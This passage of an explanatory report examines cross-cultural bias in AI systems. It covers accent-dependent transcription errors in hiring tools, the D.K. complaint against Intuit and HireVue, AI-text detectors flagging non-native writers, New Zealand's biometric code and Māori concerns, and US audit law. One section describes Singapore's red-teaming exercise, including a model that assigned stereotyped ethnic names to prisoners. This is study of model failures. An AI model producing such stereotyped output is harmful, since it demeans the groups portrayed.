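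Cheng, Clemmensen and Das (2026), in *Linguistic Distance Segregates Latent Representations in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, found that recognition errors in English rise with the distance between English and the speaker's first language. The association was significant for every model they tested, though its strength varied between models and datasets. This is another reason to distrust a single figure for India. Hindi is distantly related to English, while Kannada, the main language of the state around Bangalore, belongs to an unrelated family. Systems would therefore probably make more errors with Kannada speakers than with Hindi speakers, and an employer could easily check this.

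Error rates can also differ between accents within one country. *Evaluating Bias in Phoneme-Based Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2026) studied software that transcribes individual speech sounds instead of words. In one dataset, most regional American accents had error rates similar to or slightly below the average, and the groups labelled "Latino" and "Asian" had the highest. Men and women had similar rates in three datasets, so an auditor who compared only the sexes would have missed the differences between accent groups.

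### From transcripts to interview scores

*Algorithm-facilitated discrimination* (Sheard, 2025) reports transcription error rates published in 2022 by HireVue, a large US vendor of video interviews. The rate averaged below 10% for English speakers in the US and ranged from 12% to 22% for non-native speakers, depending on their country of origin, with speakers from China at 22%. At these rates, a 200-word answer would contain 44 errors for a speaker from China and fewer than 20 for an American. HireVue defended its rates by saying that a rival service's could reach 45% for Chinese speakers. It estimated the error rate of human transcription at 5–10% but considered it too slow and expensive for millions of answers.

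Sheard interviewed 23 people in Australia in 2022 and 2023, including 18 recruiters, five of whom had used video interviewing systems. Two participants had asked their vendors whether accents would put applicants at a disadvantage. Both received assurances, one of them that the system was "really good at understanding accents", but neither received any evidence. The question was particularly relevant to Australian applicants because only 6% of the applicants whose interviews HireVue had used to train its scoring came from Australia or New Zealand, while 78% came from North America.

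The people Sheard interviewed expected transcription errors to lower the scores of non-native speakers. One pointed out that the score would then measure English-language ability instead of communication skills. Their worries are informed, but the study did not measure anyone's score. Sheard also argues that applicants cannot score highly if the software gets their words wrong. That can't be true in general, since Hickman and colleagues found that extra transcription errors for some groups did not meaningfully bias the interview scores. Perhaps most errors are harmless, like "data base", and few are serious, like the missing "no". Average scores could then stay about the same while a few applicants lost many points.

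Transcription errors can also influence human recruiters who watch recordings with automatic subtitles. In an experiment, *Lost in Transcription* (2026) found that viewers rated speakers lower when the subtitles contained errors. The penalty was the same for speakers with standard American accents and those with other accents. But if the software makes more errors for one group, that group will be penalized more, even by recruiters who treat every accent alike.

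### The complaint against Intuit and HireVue

The best-known legal complaint about this problem concerns D.K., a Deaf Indigenous woman from the Pawnee Nation who worked for several tax seasons at Intuit, which makes the tax software TurboTax. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) filed the complaint for her in March 2025 with Colorado's civil rights agency and the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC).

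According to the ACLU's *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025), D.K. applied for promotion to manager in 2024, and Intuit asked her to record an interview on HireVue's platform. She requested human captioning to follow the spoken questions. Intuit replied that the software had subtitles, but she found no way to turn them on and had to rely on her browser's less accurate captions. Intuit rejected her. She later received feedback to give more concise and direct answers and to "practice active listening".

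The ACLU argues that HireVue's software probably mistranscribed D.K., who has a deaf accent, and scored her lower as a result, and that such software works less well for speakers of Indigenous varieties of English. It cites a study in which speech-recognition systems got half the words wrong, on average, for deaf and hard-of-hearing speakers. But the complaint includes neither her transcript nor her score. D.K. inferred from the feedback's return address and generic wording that software had written it. HireVue's chief executive told HR Dive, a trade publication, that Intuit "did not use a HireVue AI-based assessment". Intuit called the allegations entirely without merit and said it accommodates all candidates. If HireVue is right, the argument about transcription and scoring fails, but the argument about missing captions is unaffected.

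An earlier episode in the *Complaint of Discrimination* shows more clearly how one error can lead to another. Intuit used software to measure how closely its staff followed scripts on customer calls. By the ACLU's account, the software failed to recognise some of D.K.'s words and wrongly reported that she was departing from the script. Her managers knew the cause but told her they could not fix the measurement. Intuit moved her from phone calls to text chat, although customers had rated her well.

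The complaint appears to be unresolved. Public Justice, a legal group that also represents D.K., lists no outcome on its case page, *D.K. v. Intuit/Hirevue*, and neither agency appears to have published a finding. In September 2025 the EEOC told its offices to close investigations of charges based only on disparate impact, according to the law firm Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). D.K.'s charge also alleges a refusal to accommodate her disability, so the EEOC may have kept it open.

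The ACLU (2026) filed another complaint in California in October 2026, against the test vendor Criteria Corporation. The complaint is mainly about an emotional intelligence test, but the ACLU also raises the concern that the company's AI video-interview tools may work less well for people with accents.

### Asylum, education and health

In an asylum case, the authorities compare a person's statements with each other, so one mistranslated word can look like a lie. *AI Translation Is Jeopardizing Afghan Asylum Claims* (2023), from the news site Rest of World, describes a Pashto-speaking woman whose claim a US court had rejected. She had told interviewers that she went through a particular event alone, but her written statement seemed to place other people with her. A human translator later found that an automated tool had changed "I" to "we" in the documents. The translation error contributed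 to the decision in this case, a link that hardly any of the accuracy studies can show, but one case isn't enough to estimate how often this happens.

In education, the best-documented example involves detectors of AI-written text. In *GPT Detectors Are Biased Against Non-Native English Writers* (2023), Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested seven detectors on 91 TOEFL essays from a Chinese forum and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. People had written all the essays, so every "AI-written" verdict was wrong. The detectors made few errors on the American essays but flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays on average. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector.

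The two groups of writers differed in more than first language, but a second experiment helps explain the result. Many detectors rely on how predictable the wording is, and people writing in a second language tend to use more common words. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the share the detectors flagged fell to about 12%, so students could avoid being flagged by having AI revise their essays. These detectors date from 2023, and a school would need to test its current one before assuming the same rates apply.

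In health care, *TRIDENT* proposes a system to help Caribbean emergency dispatchers decide which calls are most urgent. It cites work by Madden and colleagues on Jamaican Patois, an English-based creole. They tested a standard version of Whisper on Patois and compared it with a smaller version that they had trained further on Patois recordings. The standard version had a word error rate of 89%, and the retrained one 30%. They also fitted an equation to their results:

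word error rate = 158.06 × M^(−0.255) × D^(−0.269)

Here *M* is the size of the model and *D* is the amount of training speech. *TRIDENT* concludes that more data helps more than a bigger model, but the exponents are nearly equal, so doubling the data cuts the error rate by about 17% and doubling the model's size cuts it by about 16%. The stronger argument for collecting recordings is that the corpus held only about 43 hours of speech, so doubling it is realistic.

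Even 30% is a high error rate for an emergency call. The design also draws on research on how people revert to dialect under stress. If callers do this, the software will be least accurate for those in the most trouble, and a test on calm volunteers will underestimate the error rate. But the Patois figures measure only transcription, so they don't show how many calls a dispatcher would put in the wrong order.

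High error rates also occur in ordinary medical conversations. *ASR Under the Stethoscope* (2025) tested recordings of psychiatric interviews in India and found a word error rate of 60.76% for English-speaking patients from the west of the country. The paper's suggested explanation, that these patients used many abbreviations, is only a guess. A psychiatrist who relied on such a transcript would miss much of what the patient said.

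### Testing the transcript and testing the decision

A test of one component, such as the transcription software, has a big advantage over tests of interview scores because its results can be checked against a right answer. Two people who disagree about how hireable an applicant is can still agree on whether she said "no". The employer also doesn't have to hire anyone or wait for performance data. Once it has recordings with checked transcripts, it can repeat the test cheaply after every software update.

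The recordings should be of real interview answers. Metzger and colleagues found that even some of the latest systems had gaps of about 10 points on simple scripted sentences and about 20 points on unscripted speech. The people who check the transcripts should know the accent well, or their mistakes will be counted as the software's errors.

The error rate from such a test doesn't show whether anyone got a different decision. The employer could check this by taking 200 recorded interviews from Bangalore, having people transcribe them, and running the same scoring model on the human and automatic transcripts. If each interview contains ten minutes of speech, there are about 33 hours of speech to transcribe. Suppose 18 applicants pass with the human transcript but fail with the automatic one, and five do the opposite. Automatic transcription has then reduced the number of passes by a net 13,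 lowering the group's pass rate by 6.5 percentage points, and 18 people have a specific reason to complain. The employer should repeat the test in London to see whether the drop is smaller there. It should also score the human transcripts twice, because a language model can give the same text different scores, and some of those 23 results might have changed without any transcription error.

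## Consulting the people affected, and New Zealand's rule on Māori

The tests described so far all start from a suspicion. An employer that checks automatic transcripts against human ones already suspects the transcription software, and in the other tests the assessor has to choose which groups to compare or which cue to change. People who live with a system can point out harms the assessor hadn't thought to look for. The assessor can interview them, set up a panel of people from the communities concerned, or ask people from several cultures to test the system.

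### Interviews about fairness in India

In *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond*, Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues (2021) asked whether Western methods of testing algorithms for fairness work in India. The researchers, all at Google, interviewed 36 people, including 11 computer scientists, nine activists and six specialists in law and public policy. All 36 had spent 10 to 30 years working with marginalised communities or on social justice, and 24 lived in India. The researchers grouped the interview responses into themes and combined them with news reports and policy documents about AI systems in use there.

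Some of the problems they heard about would corrupt the data an ordinary audit relies on. Women took out loans in the names of male relatives because they expected credit-scoring software to be biased against women. A lender that compared repayment by sex would attribute those women's repayments to men. In door-to-door surveys, male heads of household often answered for the women, and the surveys recorded the answers as the women's.

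Other problems involved proxies. Many Indian postcodes contain both slums and expensive houses, so a postcode often reveals less about its residents than it would in a segregated Western city. A motorbike is a sign of wealth in a village but not in Mumbai. Members of the Hijra community, a marginalised group of intersex and transgender people, may share one home, and software designed for family households could treat them as fraudsters.

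Sambasivan and colleagues' three main claims are that Indian data often misrepresent people, that developers hold themselves to lower standards for Indian users than for Western ones, and that Indian institutions adopt AI with too little scrutiny. They conclude that adapting a model's outputs to local ideas of fairness can be "window dressing" when its makers are distant from the people it affects. One interviewee described communities that didn't know whom to ask for help when their welfare payments stopped, and testing the welfare system for caste bias would not have given them someone to contact.

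The interviews are good evidence that such problems occur, but they don't show how often, because the paper mostly reports what "many" or "several" respondents mentioned instead of giving counts. Most interviewees were describing other people's experiences. The interviews were in English, which only 10% of Indians understand, according to the paper. The researchers acknowledge that they come from privileged classes or castes.

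### Singapore's multicultural red-teaming exercise

In November 2024 Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit, brought together 54 experts in fields such as linguistics, sociology and cultural studies for red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail. The experts, from nine Asian countries, tested four models (Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1, Aya 23 and SEA-LION) in English and in a language of their own country.

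IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025) describes how the participants first decided what to look for. The organisers gave them nine categories of bias, based on a US test set. Participants supplied examples from their own countries and voted on which categories mattered most.

| Country | Priorities, in order |
|---|---|
| China | National identity, geography, gender |
| India | Caste, religion, gender |
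| Indonesia | Socio-economic status, geography, religion |
| Japan | Gender, socio-economic status, race or ethnicity |
| Malaysia | Race or ethnicity, religion, socio-economic status |
| Singapore | Race or ethnicity, religion, socio-economic status |
| South Korea | Gender, geography, physical appearance |
| Thailand | National identity, socio-economic status, geography |
| Vietnam | Geography, gender, age |

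Caste and physical appearance were not on the organisers' list. Age was on it, but the Vietnamese participants were worried about bias against the young, the opposite of the usual Western concern. Majority votes also tend to drop problems that affect a minority. No country put disability or sexual orientation among its top three, although both were on the list.

Participants wrote prompts as ordinary users would, without trying to trick the model, and flagged any response they considered biased. A flagged response counted as harmful if a trained annotator agreed. In one example from Singapore, a participant asked the model to write a conversation between three prisoners convicted of gambling, drunkenness and drug use. The model gave the gambler a Chinese name, the drunk an Indian name and the drug user a Malay name. A reader who didn't know Singapore's racial stereotypes would probably not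 have noticed the bias.

| Part of the exercise | Responses flagged | Accepted as harmful | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| In person, English | 829 | 408 | 49% |
| In person, regional languages | 1,380 | 927 | 67% |
| Online, all languages (308 participants) | 3,104 | 1,887 | 61% |

IMDA takes the results as a sign that the models' safeguards may be weaker in regional languages. This is plausible, but the acceptance rates are poor evidence for it because they measure how often annotators agreed with participants, not how often prompts produced bias. Staff affiliated with IMDA judged the English responses, while each country had its own annotator for the regional language, so the gap could partly reflect stricter judging in English. Participants may also have written more effective prompts in their own languages. IMDA's *Stress-testing AI* (2025) also reports that participants from some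 countries found it easier to get harmful responses in English.

The organisers invited experts for their knowledge of their own cultures, but annotators then rejected about half of what those experts flagged in English. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) cites research in which members of a stereotyped group rated the same conversation as more harmful than outsiders did, so outside annotators may have missed real harms.

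But some of the flags were doubtful. A participant objected when a model suggested cities in Bihar to a Bihari man looking for a partner, and IMDA thinks it may be wrong to penalise that answer. Other prompts forced the model to pick which of two groups was more likely to commit a crime, and it may have picked the one named first because of the order. An assessor should therefore publish the disagreements, with each side's reasons, as well as the annotators' verdicts.

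The models date from 2024, so the counts are weak evidence about current ones. The method is less dated, and the *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) lists the exercise as good practice. IMDA repeated the exercise in January 2026 with more than 80 experts from 14 countries, but its *Challenge Report* (2026) covers leaks of confidential data, not bias.

### New Zealand's Biometric Processing Privacy Code

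Singapore's exercise was voluntary, but New Zealand law requires organisations that use biometric systems to consider cultural effects. The requirement is in the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Biometric Processing Privacy Code 2025* (2025), which covers automated systems that identify people, verify who they are or sort them into categories using their faces, fingerprints, voices or movements. The Code has applied to new uses since 3 November 2025 and to existing uses since 3 August 2026. The Commissioner must begin reviewing it by 3 November 2028.

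Before collecting biometric information, an organisation must have a lawful purpose, show that the system is effective and that no equally effective alternative carries less privacy risk, and put reasonable safeguards in place. It must also believe, on reasonable grounds, that the processing is proportionate to the likely impacts on individuals. An organisation that can't yet show that its system is necessary may run a trial of up to six months and extend it once by up to six more, but the trial must still be proportionate.

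The proportionality test has three parts: the privacy risk, whether the benefit outweighs that risk, and "the cultural impacts and effects of biometric processing on Māori".

Privacy risks include surveillance, insecure storage and misidentification, which can be more common for some ethnic groups. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner advises that the risk is higher when the system affects many people, when errors have serious consequences, or when one side has much more power, as an employer does over its staff.

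How large the benefit must be depends on who receives it.

| Who benefits | Standard the benefit must meet | Example in the guidance |
|---|---|---|
| The public | It outweighs the privacy risk | Faster and more secure passport checks |
| The people whose information is collected | It is clear, and outweighs the risk | Quicker entry for customers who choose face recognition over an access card |
| The organisation | It outweighs the risk to a substantial degree | Fingerprint checks that protect a restricted database |

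An organisation can't add several small benefits together to pass. The guidance gives the example of a shop that wants face recognition to alert staff when someone on a watchlist enters. The shop must assess the protection of staff and customers separately from the prevention of theft. Protecting people is a public benefit, so it only has to outweigh the risk. Preventing theft benefits the shop, and that benefit has to outweigh the risk substantially.

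This is a sensible safeguard against vague claims of benefit, but weighing privacy against safety still takes judgement. The Code provides no common scale for the two, and the organisation that wants the system does the weighing. The organisation does not have to publish its assessment, but it must tell people where they can read it if it is published, or whether they can ask for a copy.

### Identifying and addressing cultural effects

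The guidance describes two kinds of cultural effect. The first is a difference in how the system treats Māori, such as misidentifying them more often than other people. An assessor can measure this with the error rates already discussed.

The other kind depends on what biometric information means to Māori. A person's face is tapu (sacred or restricted) and connected to their whakapapa (genealogy). Moko, traditional facial tattoos, carry information about a person's ancestors and origins. Misusing an image that includes moko can therefore harm the person and their wider family, even if the software never analyses the tattoo. A system could recognise every tattooed face, pass an accuracy test and still cause this harm.

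Organisations must first make a reasonable effort to identify such effects, and then consider whether and how to address them. The guidance expects them to ask:

- whether they should engage with Māori, and if so whether with families, hapū (groups of related families), iwi (tribes), individuals or wider communities;
- how likely the system is to discriminate against Māori;
- which tikanga, or customs, it affects, and whether the planned use respects them;
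- whether the use fits the principles of Māori data sovereignty, the view that Māori have inherent rights over data about them;
- whether Māori will help to govern, oversee or audit the system.

An organisation without the expertise to answer should consider hiring cultural advisers. The duty applies even if it doesn't record ethnicity, because almost any biometric system in New Zealand will process Māori information. The guidance says general population figures can help the organisation estimate how many Māori its system will affect. This estimate is enough for it to consider the meaning of moko, but to find out whether the error rate is higher for Māori, it would still need test data from people who have stated their ethnicity.

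Suggested remedies include keeping Māori biometric information in New Zealand, storing data about living people separately from data about the dead, letting people challenge results, and responding to a violation with an apology or reparation. The Code does not require an organisation to remove every harm, but the guidance treats a failure to address an effect as one factor that may make the processing less proportionate. The Code also does not require consultation in every case, only a decision on whether it is appropriate.

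The Code would also probably not cover the interview tool in the London and Bangalore example if the employer began using it in Auckland. A tool that transcribes an answer and rates the words does not seem to identify the speaker, verify who they are or categorise them by a physical trait, so its owner would have no duty under the Code to consider how it affects Māori applicants. The Code does bar organisations from using biometric information to infer personality or mood, with narrow exceptions such as accessibility and serious threats to safety, and this ban would cover a tool that judged applicants' personalities from their faces or voices.

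### Tahu Kukutai's criticism

Tahu Kukutai, a Māori professor of demography at the University of Waikato, has been a prominent critic of the Code. In an April 2025 article in *Science*, quoted in Biometric Update's *Maori expert criticizes New Zealand’s biometric code*, she wrote that the draft's assessment of cultural effects "falls short of Māori expectations" and of what the Commissioner's office had indicated during consultation. She also argued that biometric information has a collective dimension because of its link to whakapapa. If she is right, a test that weighs benefits against impacts on individuals will leave out collective impacts.

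Her most specific complaint concerns consent. In Te Waha Nui's *Māori concern over data privacy puts spotlight on Privacy Commissioner* (2025), she said that early proposals included "free, prior and informed consent" and limits on web scraping, but that these later disappeared, "and cultural considerations as well". According to Biometric Update's *New Zealand biometrics code faces Māori criticism over consent*, she attributes the changes partly to pressure from industry groups.

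She is right about consent, because the Code does not make it a general condition. The remark about cultural considerations goes too far if taken literally, because the Code issued the following month kept cultural effects on Māori as one of the three parts of the proportionality test.

The Commissioner's office declined to comment before it issued the Code, but its guidance now says that this kind of consent is a good way to address cultural effects but "will not be appropriate or feasible for all circumstances". Consent is free only if people have a genuine alternative. An office can offer an access card instead of a face scan, but a supermarket that scans everyone at the door to find people on a watchlist can't let them opt out without defeating the purpose. Requiring consent everywhere would therefore prohibit some systems. That may be the right policy for shops, but regulators should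 debate it as a decision about whether to allow watchlists.

Individual consent wouldn't fully address Kukutai's concern either, because one person can't consent for everyone who shares their whakapapa. *Protecting Māori data* (Kukutai and Watts, 2025) proposes a separate code for data about whakapapa and about Māori who have died. The code would require consent and provide for independent Māori oversight.

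It is too early to judge how well the Code works, because it has covered existing systems only since August 2026. An earlier dispute shows what the Commissioner will have to weigh. In 2024 the supermarket group Foodstuffs tested face recognition in 25 stores. According to a review, the trial prevented 100 incidents of serious harm, a 16% reduction. The same year, staff at a Foodstuffs supermarket confronted a Māori woman after wrongly identifying her as a shoplifter. The Commissioner found in 2025 that the trial complied with the Privacy Act. Under the Code, Foodstuffs would also have to consider the effects on Māori specifically, but could still conclude that the benefit was large enough to justify using face recognition.

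### Who speaks for a group

A consultation with "the community" can end up including only the people who are easiest to reach. Japan's six participants in the Singapore exercise came from two universities, a national research institute, the government's AI safety institute and a deep learning association (University of Tokyo, 2024). They were well placed to find gender bias in Japanese, but less able to say what a factory worker or a Korean resident of Osaka would find harmful. IMDA itself says that such small groups may not represent the diversity within each country.

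Recruiting a wider range of people takes effort. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) needed participants from four Asian countries but found only dozens from China and Singapore on Prolific, a commonly used recruitment platform. It used local recruitment firms instead and varied its approach by country, seeking people from different regions in China and from different ethnic groups in Singapore.

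The right people to ask depend on the question. An iwi can explain its tikanga with an authority that a randomly chosen Māori shopper doesn't have. But the shopper whom staff wrongly accused of theft knows more about what happened at the till and whether anyone put it right. Kukutai is an expert and a critic, not an elected representative. However, in Te Waha Nui's report, Te Tihi o Ruahine, an alliance of nine hapū, iwi and Māori organisations, raised similar worries about consent.

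Consulting even one hapū may not produce a simple answer. In *If it don’t talk, it's not whakapapa data*, Pēpi Tarapa‐Dewes and Kukutai (2026) talked with families of Ngāti Tiipa and identified three kinds of whakapapa data: those connecting people with their relatives, with significant places and with the spiritual realm. Whether something counted as whakapapa data depended on the context, so a fixed list of sensitive data types would have missed some of it.

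Job applicants in Bangalore have no equivalent of an iwi, but the employer could pay a sample of them to talk to someone outside the hiring team, in Kannada or Hindi if they prefer. The sample should include people the tool rejected and people who abandoned the interview. Indian staff at the company are easier to find, but the tool treated well those who were hired through it.

Consultation becomes tokenism when it can't affect the outcome. New Zealand's government developed Identity Check, an online service that verifies people by their faces, without consulting Māori specifically, according to a September 2022 memo quoted in Biometric Update's *NZ's ID verification program is inaccurate and skipped engagement with Maori*. The government agreed on an approach to engagement only after building the service. Māori advisers could have warned at the design stage that facial tattoos might affect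 the service's accuracy.

The Biometric Code is a harder case. Muru-Lanning, Newbold and colleagues (2024), a team that includes Kukutai, commented on three earlier papers before responding to the 2024 draft. The Commissioner still left out mandatory consent. A regulator has to hear from many sides, so rejecting a request is not in itself tokenism, but people who took part in several rounds of consultation should get a detailed explanation.

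### From an account to a decision

Suppose the employer interviews 20 rejected applicants in Bangalore, and three say they recorded their answers on a borrowed phone in a crowded room. Three accounts can't show how common this is or whether it lowered anyone's score. But the employer can ask all applicants what device they used and where they recorded, then compare the scores and transcription errors of those who borrowed a phone with everyone else's. It could also offer a quiet room at its office immediately, because that costs little and would help even if the effect on scores is small.

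Twenty interviews are enough to find common problems but not rare ones. If a problem affects one applicant in ten, a random sample of 20 has an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of including at least one affected applicant. If it affects one in a hundred, the chance is 18%. The employer therefore also needs a way for any applicant to report a problem, and someone with the authority to act on a single report.

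Some objections don't need a follow-up test because they aren't about accuracy. A Māori employee who doesn't want her company to store images of her moko would still object if the software made fewer mistakes. The company can give her an access card instead. If it refuses, its assessment should record her objection and why it refused.

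## United States: audit laws in practice and the retreat from disparate impact

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, is the closest US law comes to requiring a cross-cultural assessment. Colorado passed a broader law that required assessments, but repealed that requirement before anyone had to comply.

### Local Law 144 in practice

Few New York employers have published audits. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and the required notices to applicants from 13. In *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick and colleagues collected every public audit they knew of as of early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports.

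A missing report doesn't prove that an employer broke the law, because employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule another conclusion. If the employer from the London and Bangalore example opened a New York office and told its recruiters to weigh interview scores and résumés equally, it could reasonably decide that it needed no audit. Nobody outside the company could check whether the recruiters followed that instruction.

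Employers also have little to gain from publishing audit results. As *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) points out, the law doesn't require them to act on a disparity, and a published figure might help a rejected applicant in a lawsuit.

The penalty for ignoring the law is up to $1,500 per violation per day, but the city has rarely taken action. In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller called enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025 ineffective. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found 17 potential violations among the same companies, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The potential violations concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the auditors,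 the data and methods, and how companies posted the results. Timko and Schmidt work for a firm that sells bias audits, so they have an interest in stricter enforcement, but DLA Piper reports the same figures.

These 32 companies were probably among the more compliant, since all had published audits. A review of this kind can't find employers that publish nothing. But one company may account for several of the 17 potential violations, and the city has not ruled on them.

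The department relied mainly on complaints and received very few. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 helpline, 75% of the calls never reached the department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer. Applicants are also unlikely to complain about a tool they don't know is being used, and hardly any of the employers in *Null Compliance* had posted the notice that would have told them.

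The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, promising to route complaints properly and review bias audits more carefully. But it declined to study why so few people complain, to set up ways of finding violations without a complaint, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had found. In August 2026, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) still said enforcement could tighten if the department carried out the recommendations.

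### Colorado's repeal

Colorado's 2024 act would have covered systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, housing or health care. Organisations using them would have had to complete an impact assessment every year and within 90 days of any substantial change. Each assessment would have had to describe the system's purpose, data, performance and known limitations, analyse any foreseeable risk of discrimination, and explain what the organisation had done to reduce it.

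The act listed limited proficiency in English as a protected trait, alongside race and national origin. An employer would therefore have had to consider whether an interview tool put second-language speakers at a disadvantage, which Local Law 144 doesn't require.

But the act didn't say how to test for discrimination, and an employer might have satisfied it with a few paragraphs based on its vendor's assurances. Employers didn't have to publish their assessments, although the state's attorney general could demand them. Applicants could not sue under the act.

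Legislators postponed the act from February to June 2026, then replaced it. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. From 1 January 2027, it will require notices, explanations and human review, but no annual assessment.

Polis had signed the original act with reservations. He objected that it regulated the results of AI systems regardless of intent, and that separate rules in each state would burden companies and discourage innovation. Business groups added that the duty to prevent discrimination was vague and that assessments would be expensive, particularly for smaller companies. Supporters of the original act, including consumer and labour groups, replied that rejected applicants rarely know that software was involved, let alone how it treated other people, and that only the company has the data to look for a pattern.

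The new duties may expose individual errors that an annual assessment based on average scores would probably miss. For example, if software drops the word "no" from an applicant's answer, an explanation might lead her to the mistake. But applicants see only their own results, so explanations can't show them a group pattern. If a tool rejects 130 applicants who speak Indian English and one in twenty asks for a review, a person would look at six or seven cases and might not notice what they had in common. Reviewers may also defer to the score, as people did in Wilson and others' experiment with biased AI recommendations. Colorado has kept the duties that help individuals correct errors and dropped the one most likely to reveal a penalty affecting everyone in a group.

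### The Justice Department opinion

Polis's objection to judging results regardless of intent is now federal policy. A 2025 executive order led the Justice Department and the EEOC to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement. On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which gives legal advice to the executive branch, made a constitutional argument for this policy in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). The EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, had requested the opinion.

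The Supreme Court established disparate-impact liability in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), a case about an employer that required a high-school diploma or a passing test score. Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991. A case has three steps:

1. The applicant shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related" and "consistent with business necessity".
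3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an alternative that would serve its needs with less disparate impact.

The Office of Legal Counsel argues that the EEOC's version of this test pushes employers to discriminate. An employer that could be liable whenever groups get different results has a reason to watch those results and change its decisions because of race. Its main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). White firefighters in New Haven did better than others on a promotion exam, and the city discarded the results, partly for fear of a disparate-impact suit. The Supreme Court held that discarding them was unlawful discrimination because the city had no strong evidence that it would have lost such a suit. The Office also reasons that government can't pressure employers into racial decisions that it couldn't constitutionally make itself.

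The opinion concludes that disparate-impact liability is constitutional as a way of detecting probable intentional discrimination, if courts apply three limits. Employers would need to show only that a practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose. Applicants would have to prove that the specific practice caused the disparity, and would also have to identify an alternative that is equally effective, taking its cost into account. This conclusion is narrower than the one in news reports, which have described the opinion as declaring disparate-impact liability unconstitutional.

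These limits would make it very hard to challenge an AI interview. Selection procedures such as aptitude tests would be presumed to be job-related, and an employer could probably claim the same presumption for an interview score. An applicant who suspected the transcription software would have to show that it caused the gap, which requires data that only the employer or vendor has. She could propose human transcription, but the employer could reply that it was too slow and expensive to be equally effective. She might succeed if other software made fewer errors at the same price.

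The opinion also attacks the rules on validating tests. The federal Uniform Guidelines of 1978, which contain the four-fifths rule, require employers to validate any selection process that has an adverse impact. The opinion counts 34 "essential" items of documentation for a study that compares scores with job performance, and calls the requirements too burdensome for the ordinary employer. The complaint about paperwork is reasonable, but without validation an employer has little way of knowing whether a score predicts anything, and having a rational reason to use a tool does not replace that evidence.

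The opinion's account of incentives is its most persuasive part, because New Haven did throw out the exam. Its reading of the statute is weaker. The three steps that Congress enacted don't mention intent, and the lower courts in *Griggs* had found that the employer did not intend to discriminate. According to the opinion, there was still at least a serious risk of intentional discrimination in *Griggs*, since the company had segregated its jobs by race. That may be a fair description of Duke Power, but the Court gave a different reason, which was that Congress was concerned with the consequences of employment practices, "not simply the motivation".

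Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) quotes lawyers and economists who point out that the opinion isn't legally binding and can't protect employers from private lawsuits or state enforcement. Title VII still contains the three steps, and only Congress or the courts can change that. Some lawyers see the opinion as groundwork for asking the Supreme Court to reconsider *Griggs*. The Center for Equal Opportunity, a conservative group, welcomed the opinion as a step towards judging individuals by their ability.

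However, private lawsuits only partly replace federal enforcement. An applicant who wins a disparate-impact case under Title VII can get back pay and a court order, but not punitive damages or compensation for distress, so lawyers have less reason to take such cases. Few applicants could pay for a statistical study themselves.

Some employers already seem to be testing less. Labour economists told Bloomberg Government that fewer new clients had sought broad audits of their employment practices in recent years. Other advisers recommend continuing to test, partly because a future administration could return to the old policy.

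### Changes at the EEOC

The EEOC has not yet rescinded the Uniform Guidelines. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reported in July that the commission intended to do so, and Law360 later reported that the commission had sent the proposal to the White House for review. The federal government's personnel office moved faster, removing references to the guidelines from its own hiring rules on 31 July, according to NT Lakis' *OPM removes Uniform Guidelines references from federal hiring regulations*, though federal agencies must still use job-related selection procedures.

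The EEOC has also begun withdrawing guidance based on disparate impact. In October it voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on applicants with criminal records, as Colvin (2026) reported in *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*. The Justice Department had criticised the commission's advice on background checks in the opinion it issued four months earlier.

The commission's December vote to end workforce reporting removes another source of evidence. Since 1966, companies with at least 100 employees and federal contractors with at least 50 had reported their workers' race and sex each year, as Olson and Savage (2026) explain in *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection*. Lucas argued that the reports encouraged employers to make decisions by race and sex, and that the EEOC could still subpoena the data during an investigation. Karla Gilbride,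 the commission's general counsel under President Biden, told NPR that the reports had helped investigators decide quickly which employers to focus on. Investigators can't use subpoenas for this, because they must choose an employer before issuing one.

Losing the Uniform Guidelines would probably matter more for audits of AI hiring tools than losing these reports. The reports counted employees, but an auditor needs to know who applied and whom the tool rejected. Under the guidelines, employers should keep records of how their selection procedures affect applicants by race, sex and ethnic group. Without the guidelines, many employers would have no federal reason to collect this information, although some state laws might still require it.

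### National origin, accent and caste

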